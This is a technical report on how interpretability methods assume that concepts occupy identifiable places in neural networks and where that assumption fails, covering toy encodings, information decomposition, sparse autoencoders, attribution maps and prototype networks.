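# Locality assumptions in interpretability methods and where they break

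## What it means for a concept to have a place in a network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what trained neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but do not write the rules a network learns, so researchers have to recover those rules from the network's internal numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks for causes inside the network. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, liken its procedure to that of the life sciences, where researchers break a phenomenon down into sub-functions and then assign each one to a part of the organism.

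The assigning step depends on the locality assumption, which is that a concept or function occupies only a small, identifiable part of the input or the network, so inspecting that part is enough. A concept here is any property of the input or of the model's behaviour that a person can name, such as "striped" or "the answer is wrong".

Whether the premise holds for a given network is an empirical question. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the unit a researcher uses to explain a network, whether one neuron or a population of them, is itself a hypothesis and needs its own evidence. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares such hypotheses.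 Entrants name the place where they think a model holds a concept. For the carried 1 in an addition, this might be two features of the model's internal vector at the second number. The activations at that place are then changed, and the model's answer is compared with the predicted one.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another, and each entry in a list is a neuron. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, every layer slides small filters across its input. This produces a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds the responses of all the filters at one position. A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. With 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 by 3 pixels after one layer and 5 by 5 after two. In a deep network it can grow to cover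 the whole image, although the cell keeps its position in the grid.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, cut the input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keep a separate vector for each token at every layer. The running vector at a token is the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to it, in two steps that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write for layer ℓ as

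h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attn is the summed output of several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that processes each token's vector separately by expanding it, applying a nonlinear function to every entry and projecting the result back. Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons all count as components. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream after layer 20 is the sum of the token's initial vector and the forty attention and MLP outputs added since, and a concept found there may have come from any of them.

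Two common experiments are ablation and activation patching. Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average over a data set, to see what changes. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring the effect on the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it computes

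z = ReLU(E h + b),  ĥ = D z + c

where ReLU sets negative entries to zero and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The columns of the matrix D are the directions in the dictionary. A column and its activation, the matching entry of z, together make one latent, and z is usually several times as long as h. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ, pushes most of them to zero. Researchers typically fix the length of D's columns at one. Barez and colleagues explain that otherwise smaller activations and longer columns would lower the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

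### Confinement, access and uniqueness

The sentence "the concept is located here" combines three claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all three. Confinement means that everything outside this place, taken together, carries no information about the concept. Access means that reading this place reveals the concept. Uniqueness means that no other place of the same kind and size reveals the concept as well. If one neuron holds a fact exactly and another holds a noisy copy that is right 80% of the time, the exact neuron gives access and is unique, but the fact is not confined to it because the other neuron also carries information about it.

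Researchers usually test access with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A good score shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel in human vision, where the category of an object a person sees can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it.

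Testing for confinement requires a different experiment, in which researchers delete the place and look for the concept in what remains. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) does this for the sound pattern that decides between "a" and "an". A probe first finds the direction d in the models' embeddings that best predicts the pattern. The experimenters then subtract from every embedding its component along d and train a second probe on the remainder. In all three models the second probe did no better than chance, and a nonlinear one stayed near chance too. This is good evidence that the pattern is confined to one direction in the embeddings, but it doesn't show whether the same is true in later layers. The result was not guaranteed, since earlier work on erasing concepts had found properties that a new probe could still recover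 after one direction was removed.

Uniqueness gets the least attention, although it can fail even when everything else looks favourable. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examined truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An existing method selects the 16 heads from which a probe best tells true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. This edit improved the model's answers far more when applied to the selected heads than to 16 random heads, which seems to support localization. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the entire model, but the random heads often did too. When they edited single heads drawn at random, 5 of 24 matched full fine-tuning, and none of the 5 had a high probe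 score.

The experiment undermines the inference from "an edit here works" to "the concept is here". It does not settle where Alpaca stores information about truth, because a trained edit can insert behaviour that a head never carried before. The selected heads did retain a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores. Barez and colleagues express a similar reservation about refusal, noting that a direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests without being the only or complete representation of refusal.

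The phrase "local explanation" usually refers to how many decisions an explanation covers, not how much of the network a concept occupies. Sharkey and colleagues use "local" for attribution methods that explain one particular decision and "global" for explanations that cover a whole class of decisions. A local explanation in this sense may involve every pixel and every layer, and a global one may rest on a single neuron.

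### One bit stored in three ways

A toy case makes the differences exact. Let s be a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, that some part of a network has to read. In the simplest arrangement, one place holds s and all other places hold noise, so all three claims are true. The network can use s just as well when it is stored in other arrangements.

In a redundant encoding, two places A and B each hold a copy of s. Reading A always gives the correct value of s, so access holds. Reading B does too, so confinement and uniqueness both fail. If the rest of the network can use either copy, ablating only one changes nothing, and a researcher who ablates one place at a time will wrongly conclude that neither is involved in representing s.

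In a joint encoding, A holds a random bit r, and B holds r XOR s ("exclusive or"), which equals r if s is 0 and the opposite of r if s is 1. Whatever the value of s, A and B are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so reading either place alone predicts s with 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Reading both gives 100% accuracy, because s is 0 when A and B agree and 1 when they differ. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, would get at most three of the four combinations of A and B right, even if it read both places.

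Access fails in this code. Uniqueness also fails, because B is as uninformative as A. Confinement holds only trivially, because nothing outside A carries s, but A does not carry it either. Ablation is misleading in the opposite way from before. Destroying either A or B reduces the output to chance, so single ablations would appear to locate s in both places, though neither contains it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) states the general limit that such interventions identify units necessary for a behaviour but do not prove them sufficient or complete.

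Suppose a diffuse encoding of s uses 10,000 places. Each holds +0.02 if s is 1 and −0.02 if s is 0, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing s from the sign of one place succeeds with probability Φ(0.02), or about 50.8%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Averaging all the places leaves the signal at 0.02 but divides the noise by the square root of 10,000, to 0.01. The signal is then two standard deviations from zero, and the guess is right with probability Φ(2), or about 97.7%. All three claims fail for any single place. Ablating any one place has no measurable effect, and a random half of the places still gives 92% accuracy.

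| Encoding of s | Accuracy from one place | From all the others | From all places | Confinement | Access | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | 100% | 50% | 100% | holds | holds | holds |
| Redundant | 100% | 100% | 100% | fails | holds | fails |
| Joint | 50% | 50% | 100% | holds emptily | fails | fails |
| Diffuse | 50.8% | 97.7% | 97.7% | fails | fails | fails |

Information theory offers a vocabulary for these cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to split what several sources tell about a target into separate parts. For two places the split reads

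I(A, B; s) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

where I is the mutual information in bits. The two copies of s make one bit of redundant information. The XOR code makes one bit of synergistic information, and it is the standard illustration of synergy, which Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, also use. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, observe that ordinary talk of locality runs unique and redundant information together: both sit in single places, once or several times over, whereas synergistic information sits in none. They also describe a trade-off. Redundancy survives damage, while synergy packs more into the same number of parts and is fragile. As for the diffuse code, each of its places carries about 0.0003 bits. Ten thousand such shares would add up to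 almost three bits, and s has only one, so the shares must overlap heavily. This is why the code tolerates the loss of half its places.

Mutual information gives only three equations for the four unknowns above, so to measure them a researcher has to add a definition of one, and several rival definitions are in use. The two-copy and XOR codes don't need an added definition, because requiring every term to be non-negative already fixes their values. Rauh and colleagues proved that, with three or more sources, no decomposition of the kind Williams and Beer proposed can keep every term non-negative and also satisfy the natural-looking condition that the information two variables share about their own pair equals their mutual information.

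Synergy can vanish when a source grows. If a bit can be recovered only from A and B together, an observer who sees A alone cannot recover it. Once that observer also sees B, the bit is fully localized in the pair and no synergy remains. Every claim about location therefore depends on whether we count A and B as one place or two.

Real systems show at least the first and third patterns. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. Silencing one side of a motor area displaced the preparatory activity only briefly, but when both sides were silenced, it did not recover before the delay ended. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. On CIFAR10, a task with ten classes, probes on a random fifth of the neurons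 came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. The same cut would lower the diffuse toy code's accuracy from 97.7% to about 81%, so the real layer looks, loosely speaking, more redundant.

The answer also depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues could discard 90% of the neurons on CIFAR10 and keep nine-tenths of the full performance, but they could discard only 20% on a task with 102 kinds of flowers. Language models show related behaviour. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that two well-chosen dimensions of a fine-tuned BERT model matched the full set on all but two tasks. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that keeping the first dimensions of a text embedding or random ones made little difference.

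The evidence for joint encoding is more indirect. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measures synergy and redundancy between pairs of attention heads in several language models and finds the most synergy in the middle layers. Riedl and Rosas add that the pattern is absent from untrained networks, and that ablating the synergistic heads disproportionately harms performance on complex tasks. However, these are measurements of the strength of each head's output over time, not of any concept a person could name. They also use a definition of redundancy that generally gives only an upper bound, and by the equation above, an overestimate of redundancy inflates synergy by the same amount. The studies therefore make joint encoding in language models plausible, but they don't show a concept stored that way.

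### Distributed representations and the choice of basis

The classic alternative to the locality assumption is distributed representation. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, traces the idea to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who held in the 1980s that all of a network's neurons store its information collectively. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term covers two different things, composition and superposition. He illustrates them with coloured shapes, an example he borrows from Thorpe's 1989 work on codes in the brain.

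Four colours and four shapes make sixteen possible objects, which a network can represent with neurons that are either on or off. A purely local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square turns on the "red" and "square" neurons. The object's representation is distributed over two neurons, but each feature has its own neuron. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on/off values form sixteen patterns. This is maximal superposition, with more features than neurons. Each neuron is on for half of the objects, and no neuron means anything by itself.

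In the compositional code, "red" has its own neuron, which gives access and is unique. Confinement still fails if exactly one object is present, because the object must be red whenever the neurons for the other three colours are all off. In the dense code, a linear probe cannot in general find "red", much as in the XOR example. In the local code, a linear probe easily finds "red" by adding up the four neurons for red objects, yet Olah sees no reason to say that the code has a feature for red.

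Superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, limits how freely those features can combine. With m on/off neurons there are 2ᵐ patterns. Features that combine freely need a pattern for every combination, 2ⁿ for n features, so n cannot exceed m. If only one feature is ever present at a time, m neurons can represent 2ᵐ features. Networks can fall between these extremes when most features are absent most of the time. Bau summarises experiments by Elhage and colleagues in which small networks had to represent many artificial features with few neurons. The networks represented more features than they had neurons only if the features were rarely active and the networks had a nonlinearity. Otherwise they kept the most important features and dropped the rest. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons that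 respond to unrelated concepts can also arise without it.

Seet and colleagues infer that under superposition any attempt to assign a concept to a specific part of a network "will typically fail". This is right if the parts are neurons, but too strong if a part can be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of weights across many neurons, because the choice of axes is partly a matter of convention. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. The axes of the residual stream have no such status, and one can rotate them without changing the computation.

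Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes "p and q" from inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂,  h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88. To test whether h₁ holds p, we run the network on (0, 1) and patch in the value of h₁ from a run on (1, 1). If h₁ were the place of p, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output is "false". Suppose we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees before patching. The first rotated coordinate equals x₁ exactly, so patching it turns (0, 1) into (1,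 1), and the output is "true". Each input is spread over both neurons but has a precise location along a direction that doesn't line up with either neuron.

Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search looks for such axes automatically, learning the rotation by gradient descent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. In a network trained to judge whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, the method found directions for the two intermediate comparisons, whether the items in each pair are equal, and these directions passed every patching test. The direction for "a" and "an" is localized in the same sense.

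The choice of coordinates has to be restricted, because with enough freedom every concept is localized in some set of coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that once nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed, any model maps perfectly onto any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. In its experiments, such maps passed over 80% of the patching tests even in randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but linear maps miss whatever a network encodes nonlinearly. The claim that a concept is localized in another basis is therefore informative only if the researcher also specifies which class of bases the search allowed.

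### Where methods look

Interpretability methods are used to look for concepts in six kinds of place, listed here roughly from the input inwards: pixels, feature-map cells, tokens, latents, layers and components. An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to the output, and readers take the high-scoring pixels to be the cause. Image classifiers whose explanations use prototypes or named concepts often tie a concept to one feature-map cell and the corresponding image patch. This also assumes that the concept occupies one region of the image. A heat map over tokens treats the vector at each token as a record of that patch or word, even though attention mixes information across tokens from the first layer onwards.

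Researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope for one latent per concept, and they fit the dictionary to the activations of one layer. They use ablation, patching and the search for circuits (small subgraphs that reproduce a behaviour by themselves) to look for functions in particular components. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that representations can spread across separate attention heads and across layers. A dictionary trained on a single layer has no straightforward way to capture either kind of spread.

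## Attribution maps and causes that cover the whole image

An attribution map divides a model's output among the pixels of an image. That output is usually S, the score a classifier computes for a class before converting its scores into probabilities. When the map, displayed as a heatmap over the image, highlights a dog, viewers conclude that the model looked at the dog, which is more than the formulas behind the map support. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), a review of how researchers use one popular kind of map, reports that they often treat it as evidence that a model focuses on the relevant region.

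### What the formulas compute

The simplest map uses the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which S changes when pixel i alone changes very slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the pixel's value:

gᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

If S is a weighted sum of the pixels, gᵢ is what pixel i adds to it. Neural networks are not weighted sums, so the gradient at a single image can mislead. Take S = min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1. The score has levelled off, so a small change in either input does not affect it. Both gradients are zero, and neither input gets any credit for the score of 1.

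Integrated gradients avoids this problem by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline image x̄, often an all-black one, and blends it gradually into the real image x. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the formula, which for pixel i reads

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

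where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example above, with a baseline of zero for both inputs, each gradient is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 from then on, so each input gets 0.5. The two shares add up to the whole difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline. This is the completeness property:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x̄)

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As α grows, S changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∂S/∂xᵢ, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in S. Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels, which also depends on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution however the model uses it, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero.

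Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, starts from a late layer of a convolutional network. Write Aᵏ(u,v) for the response of filter k at cell (u,v) of the feature map. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of S with respect to Aᵏ over all cells, which yields one weight wₖ per filter. It then computes

L(u,v) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ(u,v) )

and stretches this small grid to the size of the image. The ReLU removes cells that count against the class. A typical grid is 7 by 7, so on a 224 by 224 image each cell ends up covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels. *FAME* (2026) objects that the receptive fields of deep networks are much larger than maps of this kind assume.

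### A correct map of mean brightness

Suppose S is the mean brightness of a 224 by 224 greyscale image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. The image has 50,176 pixels, so the gradient of S with respect to each is 1/50,176. If every pixel's brightness rises by 0.1, S also rises by 0.1. Integrated gradients, with the original image as the baseline, attributes 0.1/50,176, or about 0.000002, to each pixel.

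A second classifier's score rises by the same 0.1 when a 20 by 20 pixel tag appears in a corner. By completeness, the tag's 400 pixels get an average attribution of 0.00025 each, 125 times as much as the pixels in the first case, although the two causes have equal effects. On a shared colour scale, the tag stands out and the brightness change is invisible. If the software rescales each map to its own maximum, the brightness map becomes a single uniform colour.

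In practice nobody has the unbrightened original to use as a baseline. With a black baseline, or with gradient times input, pixel i gets an attribution of xᵢ/50,176, so the map is a copy of the image. On a chest X-ray, the map would highlight the ribs and heart, and a viewer might well conclude that the model had examined the heart. Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 copy of the image if the last layer has a single filter that averages the brightness of each 32 by 32 block.

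The shares do add up to S, and a bright pixel does add more to the mean than a dark one. But shuffling all the pixels would erase the heart from the image and leave S unchanged. The rise of 0.1 doesn't depend on any particular region either, since undoing the brightening in any 20 by 20 patch lowers S by the same 0.0008, less than 1% of the rise. Mean brightness is thus a diffuse encoding in the sense of the previous section, with pixels as the places.

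The copying may also help explain why maps look convincing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2018 finding that maps can still look plausible after researchers randomize the model's weights. A formula that multiplies by the input copies the image's outlines into the map under almost any weights.

### Tests with planted signals

In ordinary data nobody knows for certain which cause a model relies on, so researchers began to plant causes themselves. Adebayo and colleagues used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the contaminated class. A model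 counted as "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and as "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal.

The first measure applies when the auditor knows the signal. It uses a standard index of visual similarity to compare the map with an ideal map that marks only the signal. Adebayo and colleagues adopt the rule of thumb that 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They tested four methods, two of which this report has not yet described. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network.

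| Method | Hand, tag | Hand, blur | Knee, tag | Knee, blur | Dogs, tag | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The stripes gave results similar to the tag. Every method failed on the blur, and on hand X-rays the best method for the tag was the worst for the blur. However, an appendix lists far higher blur scores for the hand X-rays, 0.49 to 0.92, under a measure that Adebayo and colleagues do not define. None of the signals in the experiment covers the whole image. Even the blur covers only the background, because they chose signals with a known location so that they would have a right answer to compare with.

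The auditor's task is harder when they don't know what signal to look for and have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this case by comparing the maps of spurious and normal models on such images. High similarity would mean that the auditor gets no warning. For the tag, guided backpropagation scored 0.64 to 0.75, but the other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps did differ between the two kinds of model. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps fail to reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone are weak evidence for that, because an auditor who sees only one of the two maps might or might not notice a problem.

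Their user study is firmer evidence. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The spurious model's median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, even among participants who knew that spurious signals might be present. The maps made people less willing to recommend the model, but not enough to reject it. Only forewarned participants using TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, gave a median of 2. The maps also produced false positives, highlighting the tag on tagged images even for normal models, which ignored it.

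Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made sure that a model had nothing but the planted signal to go on. They took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random and altered only the images that now carried the positive label. A model can then beat 50% accuracy, beyond luck, only by using the alteration. The alterations were blur at the edges, dimming at the centre, a stripe of shifted hue, a stripe of noise and a watermark. Each had a known effective region F, the set of pixels it could change, and the measure was the share of the map that fell inside it:

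Attr%(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

where sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i. Of 100 models, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, so their maps should have scored close to 100%. None of the five methods did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides credit among pixels by a rule from game theory. It averaged 69% where the region took up 40% of the image, and a random map would have scored 40% there. The methods often picked up the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a model can rely on either.

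If the effective region is the whole image, every map scores 100%, including a random one, so this measure cannot test a map of mean brightness.

### Colour, texture, image quality and counting

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, brightened chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts so that a model could learn brightness as a shortcut. They class such shifts of brightness or colour as non-localizable. They note that grouping images with similar heatmaps, an established way to find shortcuts, works only for biases that recur in similar positions. Grouping images by the contributions of units in a hidden layer did reveal the brightness shortcut. In a separate model for skin cancer, sorting the units themselves revealed a cluster that responded to a bluish tint. A cause with no particular place in the image can therefore still be located in the network.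 Inspecting the results took human judgement, though, and the brightness was not clearly visible when they sorted units in the chest X-ray model.

The evidence that a photo is fully computer-generated is "a statistic spread over the frame", according to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a detector for fake product-review photos and tested 17 attribution maps on it. For each map, they blurred regions in the order the map ranked them, measured how far the detector's score fell, and subtracted the fall for a random ranking. On 200 real photos with one edited object, 12 maps beat the random ranking, compared with 8 on 60 fully generated images. Integrated gradients beat it on both sets, though its advantage shrank from 0.119 on the edited photos to 0.069 on the generated ones. No variant of Grad-CAM beat it on either set.

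This result suggests that maps can be useful even when a cause covers the whole frame. The evidence can be stronger in some places than in others, and a good map can rank those places first. A map can't do this for a rise in mean brightness, because patches of equal size contribute equally to it. The result also depends on the deletion method. Blurring a patch barely changes its mean brightness, so this test would show almost no effect for a detector that used only brightness. On an earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues found that replacing regions with an average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the advantage for one family of maps.

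*BarkNet-Lite* (2026) tests Grad-CAM on texture, using a network that recognizes twenty kinds of tree by their bark. Over 200 images, Grad-CAM modestly outperformed a random map. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.298 for Grad-CAM and 0.342 for the random map. The area under the curve for restoring regions in the order of the map, where higher is better, was 0.476 and 0.354 respectively. *BarkNet-Lite* attributes the small gap to evidence that spreads across the trunk. That is plausible, but a coarse 7 by 7 grid would also narrow the gap. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) also reports that trivial maps, such as randomly uniform ones, can easily get misleadingly good scores on such metrics.

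A count is a property of a set of objects, not of any single object. If S equals the number of apples in a picture, integrated gradients against an apple-free baseline gives each apple a total attribution of about 1. If S only registers that apples are present, each apple gets a smaller share, but the two maps can look the same after rescaling. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a related failure in which a model that reasons in steps is asked to count red apples, and the map often splits across all of them at once instead of moving from one to the next. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) reports that models can attend to the right objects and still miscount them, though this result concerns attention, not attribution.

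The tests on texture and generated images mostly measure whether a map beats chance, and hardly ever whether a person could name the cause from it. The evidence on counting maps consists of examples. Even less is settled about spatial arrangement, and *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* leaves complex layouts to later work. The difficulty probably carries over, since a map for "the cup is left of the plate" can mark the cup and the plate without marking their order.

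### Where and what

Maps can also fail when the cause is compact and the map finds it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) applied three methods, including integrated gradients, to two face classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". All the maps marked the nose, and a reader could not tell the two classifiers apart from them. This is a single illustration, not a measured comparison, but there is a general reason for it. If one score is the exact negative of another, their gradients differ only in sign, so the many maps that display absolute values are identical for both scores.

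The map marks the right pixels here, but it doesn't show the viewer which property of those pixels the model uses. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe this as the difference between "where" and "what". In their example, a model estimates the ages of three people, and the map marks the eyes each time. By their analysis, the model relied on large irises for the child, on visible white of the eye and eyebrows for the young adult, and on wrinkles for the person over sixty. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also complains that attribution methods show where a model looks while "leaving humans to guess" at the features. Part of the problem is that a user may be asking a different question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, find no consensus on what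 the maps are for, and distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?"

### The case for maps, and two alternatives

Attribution maps have a good record on compact signals. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) took 232 classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and for each class picked the five neurons in a network's next-to-last layer that contributed most to it. Paid workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps, and judged whether the neuron responded to the object (core) or to something else (spurious). They marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious, including one that responded to fingers in pictures of plasters. Singla and Feizi then used the heatmaps as masks on many more images and added noise to the masked regions to test whether they affected the model's predictions. The results supported the maps. For the class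 "drake", noise in any of the spurious regions cut a standard model's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in any of the core regions cut it by less than 5%.

Singla and Feizi acknowledge that the defence has limits, warning that their approach might miss signals that are not spatial. In one of their images, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and they had to generate an image that exaggerated the feature to learn that the neuron responded to the wires.

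Counterfactual images extend that last step. Cohen and colleagues use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code z and rebuilds the image from it. They move the code against the gradient of the classifier f,

z′ = z − λ ∂f/∂z

and increase λ until the classifier's output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The rebuilt image shows what had to change. They then run other classifiers on it and divide the change in each one's output by the change in the first. For the two noses the answer was clear: edits that made a nose less "pointy" raised the "big nose" output by 0.86 of the amount on average, and edits in the other direction gave 0.42. The method isn't tied to regions, so it could in principle reveal a change in overall brightness. It needs a separate autoencoder and a few seconds per image, and it is blind to any feature the autoencoder cannot vary. With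 photographs of birds, Cohen and colleagues' autoencoder had difficulty changing features at all.

Achtibat and colleagues propose keeping the map but splitting it by concept. They start with a method that passes the score backwards from layer to layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. They block this flow except through one chosen filter, which gives a map for that filter, and they add example images in which the filter mattered most. For an image of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary map marked the head. The split maps showed a red spot and black eyes on the head and dots on the body, and the dots contributed most. Adding up a filter's map gives its total contribution, which does not shrink when the evidence covers more pixels. In the brightness example, that total would be 0.1 each for the brightness and the tag.

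*ConEx* (2026), a later concept-level method, also beats pixel-based maps on deletion and insertion tests. But this approach moves the locality assumption from pixels to the units of a hidden layer. A person has to name each filter from its examples, and the name is reliable only if the filter responds to one concept. Pahde and colleagues list the known exceptions: filters that respond to several unrelated concepts, and concepts that several filters share.

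Some whole-image causes can be identified without either tool. The first version of Kuturin and colleagues' detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out photos, using a standard measure of precision and recall. But the real photos were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the experimenters re-encoded the generated images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The detector had mostly learned to recognize the file format, which affects the whole image. Re-encoding is an easy and direct test, but someone has to suspect the file format first.

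## Prototypes, concept bottlenecks and the region behind a feature-map cell

Attribution maps explain a classifier after training. Some researchers instead build the explanation into the classifier, so that the quantities a user sees also produce the prediction. Prototype networks do this by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images. Concept bottlenecks first predict named properties, such as "red wing", and then use them to predict the class. In both designs, users often read a cell of a feature map as a description of the image region at the same position.

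### How ProtoPNet draws a box

Most prototype networks descend from ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested mainly on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network, called the backbone, turns a 224 by 224 photograph into a feature map of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector z of 128 to 512 numbers. The model also has ten prototypes for each species, which are learned vectors p of the same length. A prototype's score on an image is

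g(p) = max over cells z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The closer the nearest cell comes to the prototype, the higher the score. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 on a head prototype for that species, which implies a squared distance of at most 0.0015, and 4.392 on a wing prototype. A linear layer then combines all 2,000 scores into one total per species. Its weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

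During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of the same species, so every prototype is the vector of one cell in a known photograph. To show where that cell is, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws the smallest box around the top 5% of values. It marks the matching part of a new image in the same way, and the user sees the two boxes presented as parts that look alike. With six different backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above that of the same network without prototypes.

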